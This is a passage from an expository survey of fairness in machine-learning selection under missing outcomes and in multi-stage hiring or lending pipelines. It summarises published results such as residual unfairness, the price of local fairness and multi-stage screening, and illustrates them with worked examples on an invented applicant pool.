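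Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, gave a name to the gap that remains among applicants after a developer has equalized the rates on past records. They consider rules that score everyone and set a separate cut-off for each group. Residual unfairness between A and B is then

(A's rate among applicants − A's rate on record) − (B's rate among applicants − B's rate on record).

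For the rule that adds weak résumés from B, this is (51.9 − 85.4) − (66.8 − 85.4), or about −15 points.

Kallus and Zhou also work out when the leftover gap will hurt the group that past selectors treated worse. Suppose a lender approved creditworthy people in A even when their scores were low, but approved only high scorers in B. Compared with all creditworthy applicants in their own group, creditworthy borrowers would then score lower in A and higher in B. In that case, no rule equalized on the borrowers can favour B, and at least one such rule must disadvantage it.

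They concede that a lender acting rationally would favour high scorers in both groups, so this condition will often fail. A weaker condition is enough, namely that past selection raised the scores on record more in B than in A over the relevant range of cut-offs. In their simulated loan market, this meant that any rule that equalized the groups' approval rates for creditworthy borrowers at between 58% and 95% left the underprivileged group worse off among applicants.

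Kallus and Zhou call this "bias in, bias out", but whether it happens depends on the conditions. In the invented pool, the weaker condition holds for some pairs of cut-offs and not for others, so either group can end up behind. A group can even look better because it was treated more harshly in the past. If loan officers held group B to a stricter standard on things that are not in the file, B's borrowers will repay more often than other B applicants with the same files would have. A model trained on those borrowers will then overestimate how likely B's applicants are to repay.

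Kallus and Zhou's main example with real data comes from New York's "stop, question and frisk" policy, whose records include only people the police stopped. They trained a model to predict which people suspected of carrying a weapon were innocent, and set the cut-offs so that, on the stop records, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. For the city's whole population, they estimated that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people, 16% of people in other groups and 20% of white Hispanic people. When they equalized both kinds of error on the records, the estimated citywide rates had a narrower range, from 15% to 22%.

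The citywide figures are estimates, since nobody searched the people the police did not stop. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match each precinct's racial make-up in census survey data. They assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, people who were not stopped resembled those who were on every other feature, including the officers' recorded reasons for suspicion. That is a strong assumption, because those reasons are supposed to distinguish the people stopped from everyone else.

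Kallus and Zhou's remedy is the same reweighting, a form of inverse probability weighting. To calculate the weights, the analyst needs the features of everyone in the population, but not their outcomes. The outcomes also have to be missing at random. Kallus and Zhou say such population data are rarely available, but an employer that keeps every application already has them. An employer that has deleted rejected applicants' files needs another source of data on who applied. In the invented pool, a weighted check on past hires gives the true figures of 51.9% and 28.8%.

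### An early demonstration with deleted records

Goel and colleagues tested how badly fairness methods of the time would fail on incomplete data. They used two standard datasets: Adult, for predicting a person's salary level, and COMPAS, for predicting reoffending. They fitted a simple classifier, then deleted from the training data everyone whose predicted chance of the favourable outcome was below 6% in Adult or 55% in COMPAS. They left the test data whole, trained several published fairness methods on the remaining records, and compared the gaps between groups.

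| Method and measure | Adult, training | Adult, test | COMPAS, training | COMPAS, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated adjustment, false positive rate | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Calibrated adjustment, false negative rate | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| Reject-option rule, selection rate | 3.9 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 26.5 |

The gaps are in percentage points, regardless of which group was ahead. All of them were larger on the test data, several at least ten times larger. But a method tuned on one set of records usually does somewhat worse on new ones even if nothing is missing, so the deletions may not account for the whole difference.

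A fourth method, which reweights the training data, gives a cleaner comparison, because Goel and colleagues ran it with and without the deletions and measured both versions on the same test data. The equal-opportunity gap rose from 2.9 points to 13.3 in Adult, and from 1.1 to 22.7 in COMPAS, when the training data had deletions. A fifth method, tried only on Adult, instead scored slightly better for fairness on the test data than on the incomplete training data (0.68 versus 0.63, where 1 is ideal).

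The experiments show that the effect can be large, but they don't measure how large it is in hiring or lending. Goel and colleagues chose the deletion rule themselves, and a strict cut-off is a severe rule because it leaves no selected cases below the line.

### Selection rates need only a full list of applicants

Unlike equal opportunity and error rates, demographic parity can be checked without outcome data or assumptions about how anyone would perform. An employer with every résumé on file can apply the new rule to all of them and compare the share selected from each group. In the invented pool, the strong-résumé rule selects 40% of A and 20% of B.

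If the employer kept only the files of its hires, this check would fail too. The rule selects 80.5% of past hires in A and 60.7% in B. The gap between these rates happens to be close to the true gap, but the impact ratio (B's selection rate divided by A's) is 0.75 instead of the true 0.50. Goel and colleagues make the same point about selection rates in general.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found this kind of error in a lending test. They used 7,414 applications from people new to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which led to a loan. They compared the average default risk that various models predicted for applicants from disadvantaged regions and for all other applicants. With every model, the gap looked smaller among funded applicants than it was among all applicants. The bank could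 have avoided this error without any more data on who defaulted, because it can predict risk for every applicant.

Some of the models also looked better at ranking applicants by risk when Coston and colleagues tested them only on funded loans. That part of the test does need outcomes, which the researchers simulated by generating defaults from a model of the funded loans. Their data were therefore missing at random by design.

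### How wide the uncertainty is

If outcomes may be missing not at random, an analyst can still ask how different the unseen people would have to be to change a conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, did this with 372,346 applications to the same Australian bank, which funded about a third of them. They assumed that applicants without a loan would have defaulted at least as often as borrowers with the same recorded features, but that their default rate would not have exceeded some multiple of the borrowers' rate.

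The mean squared error of a credit score was 0.143 with a multiple of one, which means the data are missing at random. It could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182 with a multiple of two. These errors are puzzlingly high. Only 2% of the funded loans defaulted within the five months studied, so a score that assigned every funded loan a 2% risk would have had an error of about 0.02. The analysis may have rebalanced the data because defaults were rare.

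If outcomes were missing at random, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. This gap persists for any multiple below 1.69, but above that the records are compatible with no gap. The answer also depends on the measure. On the ranking score, the two groups were almost level to begin with, at 0.616 and 0.603. With a multiple of only 1.25, the ranges were 0.581–0.654 and 0.567–0.653, so it is impossible to tell from the records which group the score ranked better.

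The bank still has to decide which multiples are plausible, and it cannot determine this from its own records. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) offers a similar tool for many fairness measures and notes that information about the people not selected could narrow the ranges.

Random assignment can sometimes help estimate outcomes for people who were not selected. New York assigns bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Dobbie, Arnold and Hull, 2021) used the differences between judges to extrapolate to defendants who stayed in jail. It estimated that two algorithms discriminated against Black defendants, although neither had race or ethnicity in its training data. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) then used the method to build algorithms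 that removed the discrimination and predicted more accurately. An employer could try the same method if it assigned applications to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much more lenient than others.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

Another approach is to predict how rejected people would have done and include those predictions in the fairness check. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study this for a selector that decides repeatedly and whose decisions can change people's later features. They first show that a fairness gap of zero among accepted people does not imply a gap of zero overall. For equal opportunity, a check limited to accepted people can never find a gap, because 100% of the able people it counts in every group were accepted.

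Predicted outcomes make the check possible, but errors in the predictions affect the result. For a comparison of how many people in each group are qualified, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates the rejected people in that group. The formula for equal opportunity is more complicated but has the same ingredients. In the invented pool, the employer hired 33.0% of able applicants in A and 22.8% in B, a gap of 10 points. Suppose its model is right on average about A's rejected applicants but underestimates B's chance of success by 10 percentage points. It would then miss 837 able people in B, and the employer would think it had hired 27.7% of B's able applicants. The measured gap would be only 5 points, so underrating the people it rejected would make the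 employer look fairer.

The true gap in qualifications stays below a chosen limit if the measured gap and the prediction bias are each below half that limit. The selector cannot observe the bias, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it by weighting the people accepted in earlier rounds. They assume that outcomes are missing at random and that the people rejected now overlap with those accepted in earlier rounds. The remaining uncertainty is smaller when more people have been accepted and larger when accepted and rejected people differ more. Their formula leaves a constant unspecified, so a lender could not use it to calculate its own uncertainty.

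They built these conditions into a learning algorithm and tested it in simulations. In the lending simulation, four algorithms without access to rejected applicants' outcomes ended with equal-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new algorithm's gap was 3 points, compared with 5 for an algorithm given everyone's true outcomes. But the new algorithm made less money, gaining about 246 units from a starting 1,000, while the first four algorithms gained roughly 625. In a school admissions simulation, no algorithm got the gap below the 5-point target, and even the one given the true outcomes had a gap of 12 points.

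A selector that retrains only on the people it accepts can also move far from the right model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct an extreme case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In a lending version of it, every applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only the 10% with a certain feature. Everyone it accepts repays, so retraining increases the weight on that feature as far as the model allows. If the lender had seen every applicant's outcome, it would have given the feature no weight and accepted everyone.

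Their remedy is to set a lower and an upper limit on each rejected person's chance of repaying, then choose the model with the lowest worst-case estimate of its losses. In a lending simulation with a fairness penalty, this gave results close to those from training on complete outcomes. How far one round of retraining can stray depends on the share of people rejected and the width of the intervals between these limits. A lender that knows nothing about the people it rejects has to use intervals from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee weak.

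### Bounds on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another rule could improve on the present one. They judge a rule by its share of wrong decisions in each of two groups and by the gap between the groups' selection rates. A rule is on the accuracy–fairness frontier if no other rule based on the same features can improve one of these three quantities without making another worse. Missing outcomes make only the two error rates uncertain, because the selection-rate gap can be calculated from all applicants on file.

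Liu and colleagues' test fills in the missing outcomes in the way that most favours the present rule. It assumes that everyone the rule would select would succeed and everyone it would reject would fail. If the rule is still not on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the selection gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

The test makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing, but it requires some recorded successes and failures for every kind of applicant, so it cannot be used when the past process had a strict cut-off. If outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, the records determine the whole frontier, apart from sampling error. Liu and colleagues warn that outcomes can fail to be missing at random when selectors use "soft information", such as unrecorded impressions from an interview. Their draft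 of October 2026 does not yet apply the method to real data, so the typical width of the bounds is unknown.

In the invented pool, the bounds would be too wide to show a fault in the strong-résumé rule. The employer hired only 8% of applicants with weak résumés. If the other 92% count as failures, rejecting weak résumés looks right even if nearly all of the 8% hired did well. The rule would pass this test even in a pool where most people with weak résumés could do the job.

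## Fairness at every stage and fairness at the end

When an employer selects in two stages, each group has a pass rate at each stage, and the group's chance of being hired is the product of the two. The table gives these rates in the invented pool for all applicants and for able ones.

| Who passes | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, résumé stage | 48.0% | 34.0% | 0.71 |
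| Everyone interviewed, hiring stage | 51.3% | 47.9% | 0.94 |
| All applicants, both stages | 24.6% | 16.3% | 0.66 |
| Able applicants, résumé stage | 56.3% | 40.2% | 0.71 |
| Able people interviewed, hiring stage | 58.5% | 56.6% | 0.97 |
| Able applicants, both stages | 33.0% | 22.8% | 0.69 |

B also does worse at the hiring stage, because 47% of its interviewees have weak résumés, compared with 25% of A's, and people with weak résumés are less likely to interview well.

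The second stage makes the disparity worse by one measure and better by another. Group B's selection rate falls from 0.71 times group A's to 0.66 times, but the gap in percentage points narrows from 14 to 8 because the employer hires few people from either group. Ratios are therefore the better guide when a process is very selective.

### The product rule

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, turn this multiplication into a rule for equal opportunity. Suppose able people in the minority group pass the first stage at 1 + ε times the majority's rate, and those who pass then get hired at 1 + δ times the majority's rate. Over the whole process, able people in the minority get hired at (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's rate. The proof needs only the fact that nobody gets hired without passing the first stage, so in each group

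P(hired | able) = P(interviewed | able) × P(hired | interviewed, able).

Dividing one group's equation by the other's gives the rule. Bower and colleagues were mainly interested in boosts that correct a known bias, but it also applies to shortfalls. In the invented pool, the calculation is 0.713 × 0.968 = 0.690.

On average, a boost for minority applicants has the same effect at either stage. In Bower and colleagues' example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. If the company interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires an expected 1.5 and 0.5. If it interviews both groups at the same rate (18 and 2) and hires minority interviewees at three times the majority's rate, the expected hires are again 1.5 and 0.5. Bower and colleagues suggest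 that the public may accept a preference in interviewing more readily than one in hiring.

A later stage can close an earlier gap only if enough people are left to choose from. The invented employer interviewed 40.2% of B's able applicants, so it could still match A's final rate of 33.0% by hiring 82% of the able people it interviewed in B. If it had interviewed fewer than 33.0% of B's able applicants, it could have closed the gap only by hiring fewer able people from A.

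The rule also requires both stages to use the same standard, ability to do the final job. Bower and colleagues find this assumption troublesome because whoever runs the first stage may have a different standard. A recruiter might count only people with strong résumés as qualified for an interview, but some people who could do the job write poor résumés because nobody advised them. In the invented pool, the employer interviews 90% of people with strong résumés in each group, so the first stage looks perfectly fair by the recruiter's standard. Combined with the hiring stage's ratio of 0.97, this would suggest an overall ratio of 0.97, but the true ratio is 0.69. The recruiter's check leaves out able people with weak résumés, who make up 48% of the able applicants in A and 71% in B.

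### Why fair parts can make an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study the same problem mainly for individuals. They use individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of selection. A number D(u, v) between 0 and 1 measures how much any two people u and v differ for the purpose at hand, and their chances of selection may differ by at most D(u, v).

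Suppose D is 0.4 for two applicants, and one has a 90% chance of passing a stage while the other has a 50% chance. The stage is fair because the gap is within the limit of 40 points. If they have to pass two such stages, decided independently, their chances become 81% and 25%, and the gap of 56 points exceeds the limit. The gap remains too large with up to eight stages. With nine, the stronger applicant's chance falls below 40%, so the process counts as fair again.

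If two people go through two identical stages, and the gap between their chances of passing each stage equals the limit D, the gap between their chances of passing both is D multiplied by the sum of their chances at one stage. This exceeds D only if those chances add up to more than one. Stricter stages therefore meet the limit, though perhaps they shouldn't. For example, chances of 30% and 10% at each stage become 9% and 1% over both. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, but the first person's advantage grows from threefold to ninefold.

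When stages have different purposes, the process can also be unfair overall even if each stage is fair on its own terms. For example, a student needs both a college place and enough financial aid to attend. The college may give two equally good students the same chance of admission, and the aid office may treat them differently for reasons that are legitimate for its own task. If one of them can't afford to attend as a result, the process as a whole has treated them unequally.

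Dwork and Ilvento also show that group averages can hide this kind of problem. Suppose half the members of one group are certain to pass a test and half have a 50% chance, while everyone in another group has a 75% chance. Both groups have an average pass rate of 75%. Dwork and Ilvento use these numbers for students who need only one acceptance from two colleges, but they also work for two tests that everyone has to pass. In that case, 62.5% of the mixed group passes both tests, compared with 56.3% of the uniform group.

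The gap appears because the applicants who pass the first test are not typical of their groups. The second test would pass 75% of each group if every applicant took it. Among applicants who passed the first test, it passes 83% of the mixed group and 75% of the uniform one. A vendor that checked the second test on a general sample of applicants would therefore find no difference between the groups.

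An applicant's chances can also depend on who else is in the process. If a company considers applicants as they arrive and stops once it has filled the job, people with friends there hear about the opening early and get considered first. Even if the company judges everyone it considers perfectly fairly, that doesn't help those who come too late. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) examines a company that picks a team and later promotes the team's best performer. Two similar people may have the same chance of joining a team, but if one is always placed with the company's strongest performer and the other with beginners, their chances of promotion are very different.

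Correcting a gap between large groups can leave a smaller group behind. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that advertises jobs online in competition with sellers of household goods, who bid heavily to reach new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see its job adverts and bids more for women in general. It now reaches enough women without young children to equalize the rates for men and women, but new mothers still see the adverts for household goods. The employer may have no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect any.

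Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of the separate parts cannot safely establish that a whole system is fair, or that it is unfair.

### Local and global fairness

Emelianov and colleagues add the feature that sets staged selection apart from these examples, namely that the selector learns more about the survivors at every stage. They distinguish fairness at each stage from fairness in the final result. Let Sᵢ = 1 if a person passes stage i, and let k be the last stage. For demographic parity, the definitions are:

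- Local fairness among survivors: at every stage i, P(Sᵢ = 1 | Sᵢ₋₁ = 1, G) is the same for both groups.
- Local fairness relative to all applicants: at every stage i, P(Sᵢ = 1 | G) is the same for both groups.
- Global fairness: P(Sₖ = 1 | G) is the same for both groups.

The versions for equal opportunity count only people with Y = 1.

The two local conditions are equivalent. Since nobody reaches stage i without passing the one before,

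P(Sᵢ = 1 | G) = P(Sᵢ₋₁ = 1 | G) × P(Sᵢ = 1 | Sᵢ₋₁ = 1, G).

All applicants enter the first stage, so the share of a group remaining after any stage is the product of its pass rates so far. If the groups pass each stage at equal rates among survivors, equal shares of each group therefore remain after every stage. Conversely, if equal shares remain after every stage, dividing each share by the one before gives equal pass rates among survivors. Local fairness relative to all applicants requires equal shares after every stage, including the last, so it implies global fairness.

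Global fairness does not imply local fairness. If an employer interviews half of group A and hires 40% of those it interviews, it hires 20% of group A. It can also hire 20% of group B by interviewing a quarter of the group and hiring 80% of those it interviews.

Dwork and Ilvento's example of the mixed and uniform groups is consistent with this result. Their second test treats the groups equally when everyone takes it, but it favours the mixed group among the people who reach that stage, and local fairness concerns those people.

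However, fairness at every stage guarantees fairness at the end only if the groups' pass rates are exactly equal at each stage. Small gaps that a regulator or an employer tolerates can accumulate. If one group's pass rate is 0.9 times the other's at each of three stages, the final ratio is 0.73.

### What local fairness costs

Emelianov and colleagues ask how much precision a selector loses by being fair at every stage instead of only at the end. They look for the selection rule with the highest precision when each earlier stage can pass only a limited number of people and the final stage selects a fixed number.

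With two stages, a rule consists of the chance of passing each stage for every combination of features. The chance of selection is the product of these, which makes the problem awkward to solve. Emelianov and colleagues avoid the product by working with cumulative chances. Let q₁(x₁) be the chance that someone with early features x₁ passes the first stage, and q₂(x₁, x₂) the chance that someone who also has later features x₂ passes both. If the selector chooses a share α of all applicants, its precision is

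(1/α) × Σ P(x₁, x₂) × P(Y = 1 | x₁, x₂) × q₂(x₁, x₂).

This is a weighted sum of the unknowns, as are the limits on numbers and the fairness conditions, which set group A's average chance equal to group B's. One more condition, that q₂ never exceeds q₁, keeps anyone from being hired without an interview. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Dividing q₂ by q₁ then gives the rule for the second stage. The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits only small problems.

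The invented pool is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the employer can hold 8,000 interviews, has to make 4,000 hires, and wants demographic parity, so it hires 2,000 people from each group. Without a fairness condition, the best possible precision is 79%. In the table, the employer always knows each person's group when hiring, but may or may not know it when reading the résumés.

| Group known at the résumé stage | Fairness required | A interviewed | B interviewed | Precision |
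|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Global | 33.3% | 46.7% | 78.0% |
| Yes | Local | 40.0% | 40.0% | 77.0% |
| No | Global | 48.6% | 31.4% | 75.7% |
| No | Local | 40.0% | 40.0% | 68.0% |

When the employer knows the groups and needs only global fairness, it can fill all of A's 2,000 places with people who have strong résumés and interview well, which takes 3,333 interviews. B has only 1,200 such people, so the employer also looks for 800 people in B who have weak résumés but interview well. Filling B's places this way takes 4,667 interviews, which brings the total to 8,000. Local fairness limits B to 4,000 interviews, so the employer finds 200 too few good interviewees and has to hire 200 people who interviewed poorly. It could avoid this shortfall by interviewing 4,667 people from each group, but that would take 9,333 interviews, a sixth more than before.

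Emelianov and colleagues define the price of local fairness as the best precision under global fairness divided by the best precision under local fairness. For the first two rows of the table, this ratio is 78.0 / 77.0, or 1.01.

They also prove that the price cannot exceed the smaller of 1/α and 1/P(Y = 1). A lottery among all applicants is locally fair and has precision P(Y = 1), so the best locally fair rule has at least that precision. No rule's precision can exceed 1, nor can it exceed P(Y = 1)/α, the precision of a selector that picks every able applicant. Dividing these limits by P(Y = 1) gives the bound. In the invented pool, where about half the applicants are able and the employer hires a fifth, the bound is 2.0, far above the actual price.

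### Experiments with artificial stages

Emelianov and colleagues used three real datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German credit) to see how much requiring fairness at every stage can reduce the quality of selection. They reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no features and split these artificially into stages. In each trial, the selector saw two features at the first stage and two more at the second, and another feature, such as sex, was the sensitive attribute that defined the groups. They tried every combination of features and a range of first-stage sizes, always selecting 30% of people at the end.

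In some trials the price reached 1.6, meaning that the globally fair selection was 60% more precise than the locally fair one. Local fairness therefore reduced precision by 37.5%, for example from 80% to 50%. The paper's introduction wrongly gives the loss as 60%. However, the best globally fair rules sometimes left a gap of up to 60 percentage points between the groups at the first stage.

Both figures are the extremes of many trials, and none of the three datasets records a selection in stages. The trials split the features in every possible way, whereas an employer collects cheap information first and expensive information later. Emelianov and colleagues also assume that the selector knows exactly how features and outcomes are distributed among all applicants, which an employer has to estimate from incomplete records.

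### Seeing the sensitive attribute early or late

The price of local fairness was generally lower when the selector saw the sensitive attribute at the first stage. In three-stage trials, it rose the later the attribute appeared. Emelianov and colleagues argue that a locally fair selector who can't see the attribute has to make very cautious early decisions, whereas a globally fair selector can make up for an early gap once it learns who belongs to which group.

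The last two rows of the invented pool's table show how drastic that caution can be. Strong résumés are more common in group A, so any preference for them produces unequal interview rates. An employer that doesn't know applicants' groups can equalize those rates only by ignoring résumés and interviewing a random 40% of applicants. Precision then falls to 68.0%, and the price of local fairness rises to 1.11.

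In the experiments, early gaps under global fairness tended to be larger when the selector saw the attribute at the start, because it could use the attribute to treat the groups differently. Emelianov and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging fairness at every stage by either hiding the attribute at the first stage or requiring that stage to be fair.

Hiding the group attribute is the less reliable of the two options. In the invented pool, it widens the gap in interview rates from 13 points to 17 and reverses it, leaving group B with the lower rate, because the employer then relies on résumé strength. Whether hiding the attribute helps depends on how closely the remaining early features are linked to group membership.

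### Repairing an existing pipeline

*Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) starts with an employer that has a fixed series of tests followed by an expensive, accurate interview. Such an employer has a strong incentive to be unfair. If 52% of those who pass the tests are qualified in one group and 50% in the other, the cheapest way to find each hire is to interview only the first group.

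Blum and colleagues require equal opportunity in reaching the interview. The employer knows how often qualified and unqualified people in each group pass each test. It can't change the tests, so it can only choose, for each group and each test, what share of those who pass and what share of those who fail go on.

In their simplest example, everyone qualified in A passes a single test, compared with 80% of qualified people in B, while half the unqualified people in each group pass. The employer can give qualified people in both groups the same chance of an interview by interviewing a random 80% of those who pass in A, or by interviewing everyone in B regardless of their result. If half of each group is qualified, 64% of interviews go to qualified people under the first policy and 57% under the second. But only 80% of qualified applicants get an interview under the first policy, compared with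 all of them under the second.

Blum and colleagues prove that, with any number of tests, a policy like the first gives the highest precision. The employer finds the group whose qualified members are least likely to pass every test. In each other group, it holds a lottery among those who pass the first test, so that qualified people in every group have the same overall chance of getting through. After that it follows the test results. The lottery doesn't lower precision within a group, because it removes qualified and unqualified people in equal proportion. Sending on people who failed a test does lower it.

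The employer can also achieve equal opportunity at every stage by holding a lottery at each one. Precision stays exactly the same, but recall falls. Suppose qualified people in group A pass two tests at rates of 90% and 60%, and those in group B at 60% and 90%. Over the whole process, 54% of qualified people in each group get through, so no lottery is needed to make the final rates equal. Equalizing the rates at each stage would lower both groups to 60% on each test, and only 36% of qualified people would get through. The employer would then need 50% more applicants to find the same number of qualified people.

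Blum and colleagues find that requiring fairness at each stage doesn't reduce precision, while Emelianov and colleagues find a "price of local fairness", their measure of lost precision, of up to 1.6. The results differ because Blum and colleagues let the number of people reaching the interview shrink, whereas in Emelianov and colleagues' model the selector has to fill a fixed number of places from a fixed pool. If that selector loses good applicants early, it has to take worse ones at the end.

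### Why averaging two fair policies can fail

An employer that cares about recall as well as precision has a harder problem, because the set of fair policies is not convex, meaning that a policy halfway between two fair ones may be unfair. In Blum and colleagues' example, the first test is informative for group A and useless for group B, and the second is the reverse. Every fair policy below gives qualified people in group A a 3/4 chance of reaching the interview.

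- One policy sends everyone in B past the first test and then follows the second, which 3/4 of B's qualified people pass.
- Another sends on everyone in B who passes the first test and half of those who fail it, then ignores the second. Half of B's qualified people pass the first test, so 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 get through.

Averaging the two policies stage by stage lets 7/8 of B's qualified people through each test. Their chance of passing both is 49/64, slightly above the 48/64 for qualified people in A, so the averaged policy is no longer fair.

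The problem arises because each stage is assumed to act only on the latest test result and the person's group. An employer could mix the two policies fairly by tossing a coin for each applicant at the start and following one policy throughout, but the second stage would then depend on the coin toss, which the assumption rules out. Emelianov and colleagues' selector can use information from earlier stages, and their cumulative chances can be averaged without breaking fairness, which makes a linear program possible.

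Blum and colleagues instead narrow the search by proving that, for each group, some best policy fully follows or fully ignores each test, except for at most one test that it follows partly. This gives an exact method that is practical when there are few groups and stages. They also provide a faster, approximate method for larger problems.

The employer also can't choose tests by ranking them one by one. In another example, half of all applicants are qualified. A strict test passes half the qualified people and no one else, while each of two lenient tests passes 99% of qualified people and half of unqualified people. Suppose the employer weights precision twice as heavily as recall. If it has the strict test and one lenient test, it should use only the strict one. If it also has the second lenient test, it should use both lenient tests and drop the strict one.

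### The cost of ignoring group membership

All of these repairs treat groups differently, which the law may forbid. Blum and colleagues examine the possible effects of requiring an employer to apply one policy to everyone. Suppose all qualified people in group A pass a test, half of those in group B do, and no unqualified person in either group passes. An employer that can consider group membership interviews half of the people who passed from A and all of those who passed from B. Everyone it interviews is qualified, and it interviews half the qualified people in each group.

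An employer that can't do so can set only two numbers, the share of passers and the share of failers it sends on. Qualified people in B fail more often than those in A, so qualified people in both groups have equal chances of being sent on only if passers and failers do. To make those chances equal, the employer has to ignore the test, even though it never passes an unqualified person. The employer's precision then falls to the share of qualified people among all applicants, as in the earlier invented example of an employer that interviews at random.

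Equalized odds, a stricter fairness standard, requires groups to have equal selection rates among unqualified people as well as among qualified ones. Blum and colleagues show that it can reduce the best achievable precision by a factor of almost 1/q, where q is the share of applicants who are qualified, even when the employer may use group membership. In the pipeline with one informative test for each group, a policy that follows each group's informative test satisfies equalized odds overall with perfect precision, but the employer can satisfy it at every stage only by ignoring both tests.

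### The case for each standard

The main argument for local fairness is that a rejected person experiences only the stage that rejected them. If an employer interviews few people from B and then hires most of those it interviews, the final numbers may balance, but that does not help the people it rejected on their résumés. The US Supreme Court similarly held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory early test. Blum and colleagues add that fairness at each stage may help win public confidence.

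If a process is only globally fair, one group may also have to attend more interviews for the same number of jobs. In the first row of the table, 3,333 people from A and 4,667 from B are interviewed, and 2,000 from each group are hired. An interviewed applicant has a 60% chance of being hired if they are from A and a 43% chance if they are from B. Applicants in A could complain about the résumé stage and applicants in B about the interview, although both groups started with the same 20% chance of a job.

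The argument for global fairness is that people apply for the job, place or loan itself, and the selector is responsible for how it distributes them. Judging fairness only at the end lets the selector use interviews where they find the most good candidates, and lets it correct a gap from an earlier stage. Requiring equal treatment among the people who passed that stage prevents the correction. If the hypothetical employer had hired the same share of interviewees from both groups, the interview stage would have been fair by itself, but B's final selection rate would still have been 0.71 times A's.

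That matters most when different organisations run different stages, as when an employer buys its screening from a vendor. Bower and colleagues hope that each organisation could eventually make its own stage fair and the whole process would then be fair. This already works for demographic parity, provided every organisation selects at exactly equal rates across groups from the people who reach its stage. For equal opportunity, the vendor would need data on job outcomes, which it may never get even for the applicants it sends on to the employer.

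## Unequal early information and balanced shortlists

In the invented pool, group B does worse partly because fewer of its résumés are strong. A group whose members are just as able as everyone else can also fall behind if the information the selector sees first is less accurate for them. Many employers try to help such groups by reserving a minimum share of the shortlist for them. How much that helps depends on how the early information relates to what interviewers look for.

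### Equal ability, unequal measurement

Economists distinguish between discrimination that comes from prejudice and statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cares only about ability still treats groups differently because they know less about one of them. *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, by Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, builds on the classic account of statistical discrimination, Edmund Phelps's 1972 paper *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*.

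Suppose two groups of equal size have the same bell curve of ability, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The employer sees an application score equal to ability plus random error. The error has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. The employer's best estimate of someone's ability is

50 + λ × (score − 50), where λ = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error).

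λ is 100/125 = 0.8 in group A and 100/200 = 0.5 in group B. An applicant with a score of 70 therefore has an estimated ability of 66 in A but only 60 in B, because a high score in B is more likely to be luck. Low scores work the other way, and a score of 30 gives an estimate of 34 in A and 40 in B. The estimates for B stay closer to the average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 compared with 8.9 for A.

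The table shows what happens when the employer selects the people with the highest estimates.

| Share of all applicants selected | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.4% | 92.6% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 1.65% | 0.35% | 0.21 |

The better-measured group dominates when few people get through, and the other group does slightly better when nearly everyone does. Thin credit files had the same effect in the lending example. The lower rows apply to most employers, since a first stage in hiring often rejects more than 80% of applicants.

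These results assume that the employer knows how noisy each group's scores are and corrects for it. If it instead takes every score at face value and selects the top 10%, the pattern reverses exactly, to 7.4% of A and 12.6% of B, because random error pushes more of B's scores to the extremes. The people selected then have an average ability of 63.6, compared with 64.2 when the employer corrects. Requiring the employer that doesn't correct to select 10% of each group would raise its average to 64.1, but the same requirement would slightly lower the average for the employer that does. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues list a 2020 paper by Emelianov and colleagues, on groups with unequal noise, among several that predict benefits from such requirements.

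### Dropping an admissions test

Removing some of a group's early information could make things worse if that information is already poor, but it could help if the group has trouble providing it. Garg, Li and Monachou study this trade-off in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. According to Farajollahzadeh and colleagues, the paper extends Phelps's model to several features, to students who face a cost of taking the test, and to competing schools.

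Both sides of the trade-off appear if the applicants above also take a test that is equally accurate for both groups, with an error of 7.1 points. A college that combines the test with the application score can explain 86% of the variation in ability in group A, up from 80%, and 75% in group B, up from 50%. The test helps more with group B because the college knew less about its applicants beforehand.

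Now suppose that some people in B can't take the test for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a high fee or the lack of a nearby test centre. If the college requires the test, these people can't apply. The college admits 10% of all potential applicants in every row.

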